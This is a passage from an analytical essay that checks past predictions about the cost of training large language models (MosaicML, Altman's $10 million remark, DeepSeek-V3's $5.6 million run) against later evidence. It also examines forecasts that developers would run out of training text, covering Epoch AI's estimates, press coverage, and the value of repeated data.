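MosaicML, an American start-up that sold software and computing for training models, made the best-known claim that training was cheap. In autumn 2022, Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, put the cost of a model of GPT-3's quality at about $450,000. In their poll of social media users that September, about 80 per cent of respondents had guessed more than $500,000 and 60 per cent more than $1 million.

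Venigalla and Li used "quality" to mean only the loss predicted by an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had published earlier that year. They calculated a loss of 2.078 for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and a very slightly better 2.071 for a model with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens. Training the smaller model would take 6 × 30 billion × 610 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²³, operations, which is 65 per cent fewer than GPT-3 needed. The price had a solid basis because they had measured their software's speed on 256 A100 chips. The quality was still a projection, because they had not finished training the model, and Besiroglu and colleagues later showed that the equation was badly fitted.

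MosaicML's later models supported the claim. In May 2023 the company released MPT-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens took nine and a half days and cost $200,000 (Willison, 2023). At the same price per operation, the 30-billion-parameter recipe would have cost about $520,000. In June the company released MPT-30B, which it said surpassed the original GPT-3 (AIwire, *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs*, 2023).

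By the previous section's estimate, GPT-3 cost about $4.7 million to train, roughly ten times MosaicML's price. A better balance of parameters and text accounts for a factor of about 2.9, and newer chips, cheaper rental and slightly better utilisation account for the remaining factor of 3.6. But GPT-3 was more than two years old when MosaicML made its offer, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the month before the poll, at about 170 times MosaicML's price.

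### What Altman called hopeless

Sam Altman seemed to take the opposite view in New Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in the region, asked him where an Indian team might build a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) reports the question more fully, with Anandan asking whether three very good engineers with "not $100M, but $10M" could build something truly substantial. Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He said that they should not try and that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

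Altman answered a narrower question than the one Anandan asked. A team can build something substantial without competing with OpenAI, and he never denied that. Many retellings then left out the budget. NDTV's *ChatGPT Founder Reacts After Tech Mahindra CEO Accepts Dare* (2023) prints the question without it. C. P. Gurnani, the head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, restated the remark as a claim about Indian companies in general and accepted the "challenge". Altman objected that the question had been about "competing with us with $10 million". On the same trip he had also encouraged public spending on AI. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea".

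The clip circulated again in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models alarmed investors and people on social media cited the $5.6 million figure as proof that Altman had been wrong. He returned to Delhi a week later. According to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*, he still thought that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive, but he now called small reasoning models "doable", though not cheap.

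### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published its calculation in full in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer inputs took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so the total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million.

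The number of hours is believable. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks and so uses about 37 billion parameters per token. The usual formula counts only these active parameters, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Spread over the pre-training hours, that is about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's maximum at ordinary precision, which is normal for a well-run project. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict a similar total, 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that DeepSeek had not evaded the known scaling laws.

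A conventional model that used all 671 billion parameters at once would have needed 18 times as much computation for the same text. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits activating only some parameters at a time, along with two other techniques, with producing the best open model of its time using a tenth of the computation of the next best, Meta's Llama 3.

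DeepSeek stated that the total left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model without one of its components to find out how much that component matters. The total is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent chips for the official run, so it also leaves out salaries, data collection and the purchase of the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. Post-training cost only $10,000 on this accounting, partly because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason from the output of one of the company's R1 models, and the total does not include the cost of training that model.

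Dario Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1 billion on hardware, which would make its total spending as a company "not vastly different" from that of American developers, BGR reported. Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the estimate, and Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Still, he is right to distinguish the company's total spending from the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek never claimed was enough to produce DeepSeek-V3 from scratch.

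Amodei also argued in an essay that the price of the run was about what should have been expected. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* sets out his reasoning. If the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, a model matching the American models of a year earlier should cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be weaker than those models by about a factor of two in computation, so a price eight times lower would be "on trend". Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, which is consistent with the "few $10M's" he gave as the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same essay, reproduced in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The factor of two is the weak point in the argument, since it is a rival's judgement. DeepSeek's own tests put its model behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions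 in English and slightly behind Claude on software engineering, but ahead of both in mathematics.

### How much goes on experiments?

If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a team that already knows what works could save most of it. The cost of the final training run would then be a better guide to what a follower pays than to what a leader pays. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this idea for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They had unusually good data because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development.

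MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each sum with the models the company released over a year starting one quarter later, since spending comes before release. They estimated the cost of each model's final run by assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because much of that stage consists of generating answers. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges to measure the uncertainty in their estimates.

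Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, failed or unreleased models and other research.

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because much of it depends on a video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 6.4 to 23.5. That is probably too low, since Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers mainly rented computing and leaves out hardware the company owns. All three shares measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share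 of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower who can skip experiments should devote a larger share of its computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and they concluded that three companies are too few to settle the question. The share may also be the wrong measure. Apart from final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing, MiniMax about $109 million and Z.ai about $189 million, so the followers spent between a twenty-fourth and a forty-first as much. That difference could be an enormous saving from copying. It could equally mean that smaller companies do less of everything and build weaker models, and the share going to final runs would look the same in both cases.

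The study does show that followers still spend a lot on experiments. If DeepSeek's spending resembled that of MiniMax or Z.ai, its $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $45 million of research computing. This is more than Cottier and colleagues' multiplier of 1.2 to 4 would suggest, mainly because Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research, including work that led to no release.

### How fast the computation needed falls

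Algorithmic progress usually means the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability, although better data also contributes to that fall. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. They can track the least computation any model has used to reach that level, or fit a statistical model that relates computation, release date and ability across many systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, collects the results. Central estimates for pre-training range from 3 to about 20 times less computation each year, and the estimate of 3 has a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 64. Ho's best guess,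 including post-training, is 10 times less each year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50.

Estimates based on recent models tend to be higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted lines to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each level of a benchmark index. In the median line, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, while an average weighted by the analyst's judgement gave a factor of 60. Lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used roughly a fifth of the computation. Ho pointed out that, taken literally, this implies a fall by a factor of 5¹² a year, or more than 240 million.

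Some lower estimates agree suspiciously well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long the requirement takes to halve: eight months, from data on pre-training; six months, from a guess by Amodei; and seven and a half months, from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That last paper studied the price of *running* models, using open models to limit the effect of competition and then factoring out the fall in hardware prices. The three estimates could easily have differed, so their agreement adds little confidence.

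Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check. Over about 28 months, the cost of renting the hardware for training fell from $76 million to $5.6 million, or about threefold a year. The computation used fell about sixfold in total, or 2.2 times a year. Both are minimum rates, because DeepSeek-V3 was probably the better model and someone may have matched GPT-4 more cheaply before it. A fall of at least several times a year seems well supported, but the data don't support a single figure.

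Part of the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is possible only because someone else has already paid to train a frontier model. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for 3 per cent of the computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model.

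The gains may also be larger for those who spend more. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues at larger scales, a small team benefits less from the same idea than a rich one. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, a few millionths of what GPT-3 used.

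### What modest budgets had bought by 2026

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own models, lists the computing used to train several recent models. The table below assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour for all of them, which slightly understates the cost of the two that used H200 chips, since those are newer than the others.

| Model | Chip-hours | Final-run cost at $2 an hour |
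|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B, from Swiss public institutions | 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, adapted for Southeast Asian languages | 76,000 | $150,000 |

The SEA-LION developers spent so little because they started from a model that Meta had already trained. The other four groups did their own pre-training, and Olmo is the most relevant to Anandan's question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the training tokens, with some help from distillation. Reinforcement learning can also be cheap. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on that stage for its M1 model, using 512 chips for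 three weeks.

The Indian start-up Sarvam has released several foundation models. In February 2026 its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that it could train competitive models for a fraction of what the big companies spend, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI can train competitive models* (2026). Kumar was describing his own company's product, and "competitive" is as vague as Altman's "compete".

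No model in the table was the most capable of its day. Ho argued in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot keep level with them. Copying good ideas helps rich companies as well as poor ones. Distillation favours followers and may cut the computation needed several-fold, but it works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A student that DeepSeek distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9.

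### Did anyone compete with $10 million?

In June 2023 most listeners would have taken "compete with us" to mean building a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at the time. In that sense Altman was right, at least up to December 2026, as no team with a total budget of $10 million is known to have done it. People who cited DeepSeek as evidence against Altman compared the cost of an established company's final training run with a new company's entire budget. MiniMax's spending is a better guide to what a follower needs. It spent fourteen times Altman's $10 million on research computing in a single year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

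If competing means reaching the level OpenAI had in June 2023, Altman's claim that it was "hopeless" eventually proved wrong. In 2023, the final training run alone cost more than $10 million. By the end of 2024 it cost about $5 million, though experiments and salaries could still have taken the total over $10 million. If the computation needed has since fallen threefold a year, which is near the bottom of the estimates, and chips have improved by 49 per cent a year, the same run would now cost about $280,000. That would leave a team with $10 million plenty of money for experiments and staff.

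MosaicML was right about the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. It delivered a model that it rated above GPT-3, and its later work implied a price within 5 per cent of the promised limit. Venigalla and Li did not claim that such a model would rival the leaders, and they would have been wrong if they had. Their prediction of "millions of unique models" trained for particular uses is too vague to score, because they gave no date and did not say whether adapting someone else's model would count.

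Altman's pessimism was better commercial advice than it seems when judged only by the cost of reaching a fixed capability. A team that waited until it could afford to train a model at GPT-4's level would have found DeepSeek already giving one away. In early 2025, in remarks published by ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted that several companies would soon produce models of DeepSeek-V3's quality very cheaply, while the leaders, probably including DeepSeek, spent much more on stronger ones.

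## Did AI developers run out of text?

In November 2022 a team at Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. The team later said it had estimated that stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Two years after the projection, DeepSeek trained its inexpensive V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and other developers were already using more. The team had projected demand fairly well, but its estimate of supply was far too low.

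### The 2022 projection

In 2022, the essay *Chinchilla's wild implications* argued that text would soon limit language models. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues wanted to estimate when. In *Will we run out of data?*, published later that year, they compared curves for the amount of text in existence and the amount in the largest training sets. Developers would have used all the text by the point where the curves crossed.

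They estimated the stock of all text, of any quality, in five ways. In one, they multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words per person per year. In another, they added up YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts and assumed these made up between 5 and 40 per cent of everything online. The results were very uncertain. For the indexed web alone, meaning the pages that search engines list, the estimate ranged from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words.

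The famous part of the forecast concerned a much smaller stock, "high-quality" text. By this the team meant the kind that developers already chose for training, which was roughly an even mix of filtered web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. For papers, they started from 114 million English articles online in 2014, added 50 per cent for later growth and allowed 6,000 words each, or about a trillion words in total. They estimated books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words and computer code at 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Assuming that these three sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of all high-quality text, they put the total at 4.6 to 17 trillion words, growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year. Some of the inputs were little better than guesses, and the appendix has the comment "I don't trust this estimate" next to one figure for the number of books published each year.

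They projected demand in two ways. The first continued the existing trend, in which training sets for language models had been doubling every 15.8 months. The second projected how much computation developers could afford and used the Chinchilla rule to work out how much text that computation would require. The table gives the median date at which each demand curve met each stock, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

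| Stock | Past trend continued | Based on computing |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 (mid-2023 to late 2025) | early 2024 (early 2023 to spring 2025) |
| All text, including low-quality | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

Both medians for high-quality text fall in 2024. "Before 2026", the phrase that became famous, described the late end of the range.

The team did not expect all this to happen as projected. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the same work, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) wrote that all their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would find a much better way to learn from limited data. They listed several developments that could make the projection wrong, including software that learns to pick good text out of poor sources. They also polled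 members of their own organisation, whose combined estimate was a 20 per cent chance that lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. In a 2023 interview that Villalobos and colleagues cite, Dario Amodei put the chance that a data shortage would stall progress at 10 per cent.

### How journalists retold it

An early report in MIT Technology Review, which Digital Scholarship quotes, warned that the usual training text might run out "as early as 2026", but the researchers had given 2026 as roughly the latest date. This mistake made the forecast sound more cautious than it was, though most of the later changes made it more alarming.

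In November 2023, The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* included both conditions, "high-quality text data" and "if the current AI training trends continue", in the body of the article but not in the headline. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* said that "the data is running out" and left out the team's assumptions. Lifehacker, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that companies might "run out of internet to burn through" in about two years. It also put GPT-4's training text at 12 million tokens, which is too low by a factor of at least several hundred thousand. The Information's *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, which took the forecast from a Stanford report, was more careful. It kept "high-quality", gave the date as 2024, which matches the original medians, and added that things might not be as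 bad as the forecast suggested.

In June 2024 the team published a revised range of 2026 to 2032, and headlines generally used the first year. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press report, gave the whole range near the top but mentioned only 2026 in its headline. Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* extended the claim to all written knowledge online, although Pablo Villalobos, the lead author of the study, said in the article that scarcity seemed unlikely to hold AI back dramatically. The Washington Times (2024) reported that models would run out of fresh data "by 2026". It also reported that computing was growing four times as fast as training data, but the study had found that computing was growing about fourfold a year.

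The researchers contributed to the alarm themselves. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, told O'Brien that there was "a serious bottleneck here" and compared the search for text to a gold rush that uses up a natural resource. But the headlines alone gave the impression that the internet was about to run out, which the researchers had never claimed.

### Why the estimate of supply grew

The revision started from the indexed web. The team estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, at 4 bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. When the team allowed for uncertainty in each input, it got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

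Two findings then raised the team's estimate of usable text. In 2022 the team had assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from curated collections, which are small. Other researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated text. From this and similar results, the team judged that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of web text after removing duplicates. The second finding was that training a model on the same text several times can keep improving it, so each usable token could count more than once. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, wrote that the first change raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold and the second raised it by a further two to five times.

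A rough version of the calculation uses middle values for each step:

510 trillion tokens × 0.2 usable × 3 for repetition ≈ 306 trillion

The published estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The team called this the "effective" stock, which includes repeated readings of the same text. On the middle values above, only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct text.

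The team found that demand for text was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models, while they thought the stock of text was growing by 0 to 10 per cent a year. They combined this trend with a second projection based on computing and got a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80 per cent range of 2026 to 2032. If developers trained small models on five times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, they would use the whole stock by 2027. With a hundred times as much, they would use it by 2025.

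When demand grows this fast, the size of the stock has little effect on the date when text runs out. In Nature's *The AI revolution is running out of data* (December 2024), Villalobos estimated that a tenfold larger stock would allow only about three more years of growth. The team estimated that private messages and closed social media hold about two quadrillion more tokens, but that adding them would delay the date by only a year and a half. That estimate also assumes that one company could obtain all of that text, which privacy law and commercial rivalry make very unlikely.

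### A worked example

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. A year earlier Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Alibaba's figure is 2.4 times Meta's, exactly the yearly growth that Villalobos and colleagues had measured. If training sets keep growing at a steady rate, the time until they reach the stock is:

years = log(stock ÷ training set) ÷ log(yearly growth)

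With a stock of 300 trillion tokens and growth of 2.4 times a year, the date is September 2027, which is log(8.33) ÷ log(2.4), or 2.4 years, after April 2025. If the stock also grows by 10 per cent a year, the date is only about four months later.

The growth rate of training sets is open to dispute. Epoch AI's data now put it at 3.7 times a year for language models. The table starts from Qwen3 and shows how the date developers would run out of text changes with the growth rate and the size of the stock of text.

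| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | June 2026 | February 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | September 2027 | December 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | February 2029 | November 2027 |

Some of these dates have already arrived. At the faster rate, the largest training sets should reach 300 trillion tokens this month, and even at the slower rate they should contain nearly 150 trillion.

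### How much text developers use

No developer is known to have disclosed a training set close to that size. The next table gives the largest published figures since 2024. Most come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models that quotes each developer. The figure for DeepSeek's latest large model comes from *The Gap Closes Again*.

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
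|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5, from Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout, from Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen3, from Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion |
| GLM-5, from Z.ai | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The largest figure roughly doubled between late 2024 and April 2025 and then stopped rising. Individual developers still use more text than before, and *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* notes that Z.ai went from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens between two generations of its model. But none of the 2026 models in the table used as much as Qwen3, and the 2026 totals are not all text written by people. About half of Kimi K2.5's tokens came from a mixture of images and text, and several developers now include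 text that other models wrote.

Developers could also train small models on far more text than the rule recommends without needing a larger stock, by reusing the same text for models of different sizes. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen3 model. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, so it was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, about 3,000 times the usual recommendation. The projection that heavy overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2025 assumed that developers would collect more text to overtrain their models.

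All these models are open-weight. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish such figures, so their training sets could be larger. Grok 4, the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, gives a rough limit. If xAI had spent all of that on pre-training a conventional model following the Chinchilla rule, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, about the ratio Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it would have needed about 130 trillion. xAI would probably have had to repeat some text to reach that total, which is still less than half of the effective stock.

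Epoch AI's table contains one piece of weak evidence to the contrary. It lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. If that were correct, a fairly small model would already have used half of the effective stock. But OpenAI has not published the number, which looks like an inference from the computing used, and the same table gives 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it.

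It is harder to say why the published totals stopped growing, because the table would look the same whether good text had become difficult to find or developers had preferred to use additional computing for later stages of training.

### Blocked crawlers, lawsuits and licences

The 2022 and 2024 projections counted existing text whether or not its owners would allow its use. Since 2023 many owners have tried to prevent that use, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) a website's owner wants to keep away. Compliance is voluntary, and according to *Web Data Diminishes*, some AI companies comply and others do not.

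*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used public training set, and other large collections. In less than a year, site owners had used robots.txt to restrict about 5 per cent of the tokens. Terms of service placed some restriction on nearly 45 per cent. The restricted share rose faster in the best and most heavily used web sources, from under 3 per cent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024, according to *Nature*.

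These refusals often come after someone has already copied the text. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked the websites behind CommonPool, a large collection of captioned images. CommonPool comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose crawler obeys robots.txt, yet 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files had rules naming that crawler. The owners probably added the rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Developers who hold the older copies can keep training on them, so the restrictions reduce the supply of new text more than old text.

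The restrictions have little effect on the projected date because training sets grow so quickly, which is also why a tenfold larger stock would delay it by only three years. If owners withdrew a third of all usable text and every developer complied, training sets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year would reach the limit less than six months earlier. Losing 45 per cent would bring the date forward by about eight months. The change in the composition of the text may matter more, because Longpre and colleagues found that the restrictions remove news and forums in particular and leave developers with older material.

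Some owners want payment instead. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital did the same in April 2024. O'Brien reported that by June 2024 OpenAI and Google were signing deals for text from Reddit and news organisations. QOSHE's *Corporate America's new data gold rush* (2026) says that the era of free training data is over and that Reddit charges millions for access. Large developers can afford such prices. Shayne Longpre told Nature that academics would suffer most from these deals, and the same is presumably true of small companies.

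Nobody seems to have published a widely accepted replacement for the 2024 estimate of the stock of text. In 2026 Silicon Canals still used the figure of 300 trillion tokens, but described the projection as one of "diminishing novelty" more than a hard deadline. That reading is sensible because much of the effective stock consists of repetition.

### Scoring the date, the shortage and the headlines

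In 2022, the team wrongly predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Developers instead found several times more of it. The team's projection of demand was much more accurate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is above the middle of the team's range for the total stock of high-quality text. It released the model in April 2024, between the team's two median dates for exhaustion. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, went well past the top of the range. If the 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens is right, the original estimate of 10 trillion had a log10 error of −1.5. About a third of that error comes from ignoring repetition, and the rest from underrating ordinary web pages.

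The authors deserve some credit for naming better filtering as a possible way to avoid a shortage, since it later accounted for much of the forecast's error. Their assumptions don't excuse the predicted date, however. Their 90 per cent range ended in 2025 and covered only the uncertainty within a model they thought unrealistic. The range would have been much wider if it had included their doubts about the model.

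It is too soon to judge the revised range of 2026 to 2032 or the 20 per cent chance of a significant slowdown by 2040. The median of 2028 now looks early, because training sets would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to get from 40 trillion tokens at the end of 2026 to 300 trillion by the end of 2028, and published training-set sizes have stopped growing.

The broader claim, that the stock of human text is finite and developers were getting close to its limits, was partly right. The stock grows by at most about 10 per cent a year, so training sets that more than double every year must eventually catch up with it, and nothing since 2022 has weakened that argument. It is more doubtful that developers were close. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 12 per cent of the effective stock, although that would be about a third of the distinct usable text if none of the tokens were repeated.

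The headlines were the worst of the predictions. "Could run out as early as 2026" is too vague to score, because no outcome would contradict it. The firmer predictions that AI companies would use up the internet by 2026 were wrong. The Economist's *AI Firms Will Soon Exhaust Most of the Internet's Data* (2024) was also wrong, at least as a headline. Qwen3's training set equalled about 7 per cent of the text on the indexed web. Even if Alibaba discarded four-fifths of what it collected, it would have collected only about a third of that text.

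Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had "happened basically last year" (quoted in SAP's *GenAI running on empty*). Three months later, Meta and Alibaba released models trained on about twice as much text as any developer had disclosed in 2024.

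## Did limited text stop models from improving?

The largest published training sets stopped growing in the spring of 2025, but models kept getting better. Many people who took the shortage of text seriously in 2022 and 2023 would not have expected that. They reasoned that a limited supply of text would limit what models could do. Besides estimating the supply, they had to assume that developers would keep getting about as much from each token as they did in 2022, and that a much better model would require more text.

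### The "data wall" argument

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made an influential version of the argument in the July 2022 essay *Chinchilla's wild implications*. In the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, Gopher's penalty is 0.05 for its limited size and 0.25 for too little text. Making Gopher infinitely large would remove only the size penalty, and it would still do slightly worse than Chinchilla. The corrected equation of Besiroglu and colleagues narrows the gap between the penalties, but the one for text is still larger. nostalgebraist concluded that lack of data was holding models back far more than size, and complained that published research was too vague to show how much text remained. The essay warned of a possible barrier but did not predict when models would reach it.

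Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, put the case for a halt more strongly, as a debate between an invented sceptic and believer. The sceptic estimates that training an AI capable of writing a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations, which by the Chinchilla rule would require 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. Repeating text, adding images and improving algorithms would each help once, but the demand for data would keep growing exponentially. The sceptic also does not expect models to generate their own data. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who won, but there is no such rule for judging whether a new piece of reasoning is good.

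Patel's believer replies that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, developers can reward that attempt, and the success rate may rise to ten in a hundred and then ninety. Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AI able to automate most mental work by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right. He thought the outcome depended heavily on synthetic data and self-play. Dario Amodei had told him that data would probably not be "a blocker", but declined to say why.

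### How much is repeated text worth?

Before 2023, most developers trained large language models on each piece of text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeating text would hurt performance. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens.

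They summarised the results in a formula for the "effective" amount of text, meaning the amount of fresh text that would produce an equally good model. It equals the distinct text plus a bonus for repetition. Each extra pass adds less to the bonus than the one before, and the bonus can never exceed about 15 times the distinct text:

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. With one trillion distinct tokens, four passes are worth 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, nearly four trillion. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 trillion, and unlimited passes would be worth 16 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing computer code into the training set could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

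The 2023 formula implies that repetition never does harm, a flaw its creators acknowledged. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which researchers call overfitting. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the problem by comparing each repeated run directly with models that had read fresh text once. A second reading was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as new text, but after that the value fell quickly. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model was trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula would put that point at about 25 passes.

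Chai and Xiong also found that, with a fixed amount of text, more computing eventually stops improving a model. With 500 million distinct tokens, they predicted that the best model would have 164 million parameters and be trained on all of them about five times. Making it larger or training it for longer would make it worse.

It is uncertain how much the largest models gain from repeated text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that larger models gain less from repetition, and that four passes is good advice only for models of around three billion parameters. Extending their formula to a trillion parameters implies that unlimited repetition would be worth only about a fifth more text. That would cut the effective stock of text from the 300 trillion tokens estimated in 2024 to about 120 trillion. But a trillion parameters is more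 than a thousand times the size of the largest model they tested, which had 600 million. Chai and Xiong, by contrast, found that the half-value point hardly depends on model size. Two passes over good text look safe at any scale, but the value of ten passes for a frontier model is unknown.

### More computing, same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with limited text and unlimited computing power. They used only 200 million tokens of text to simulate a future shortage.

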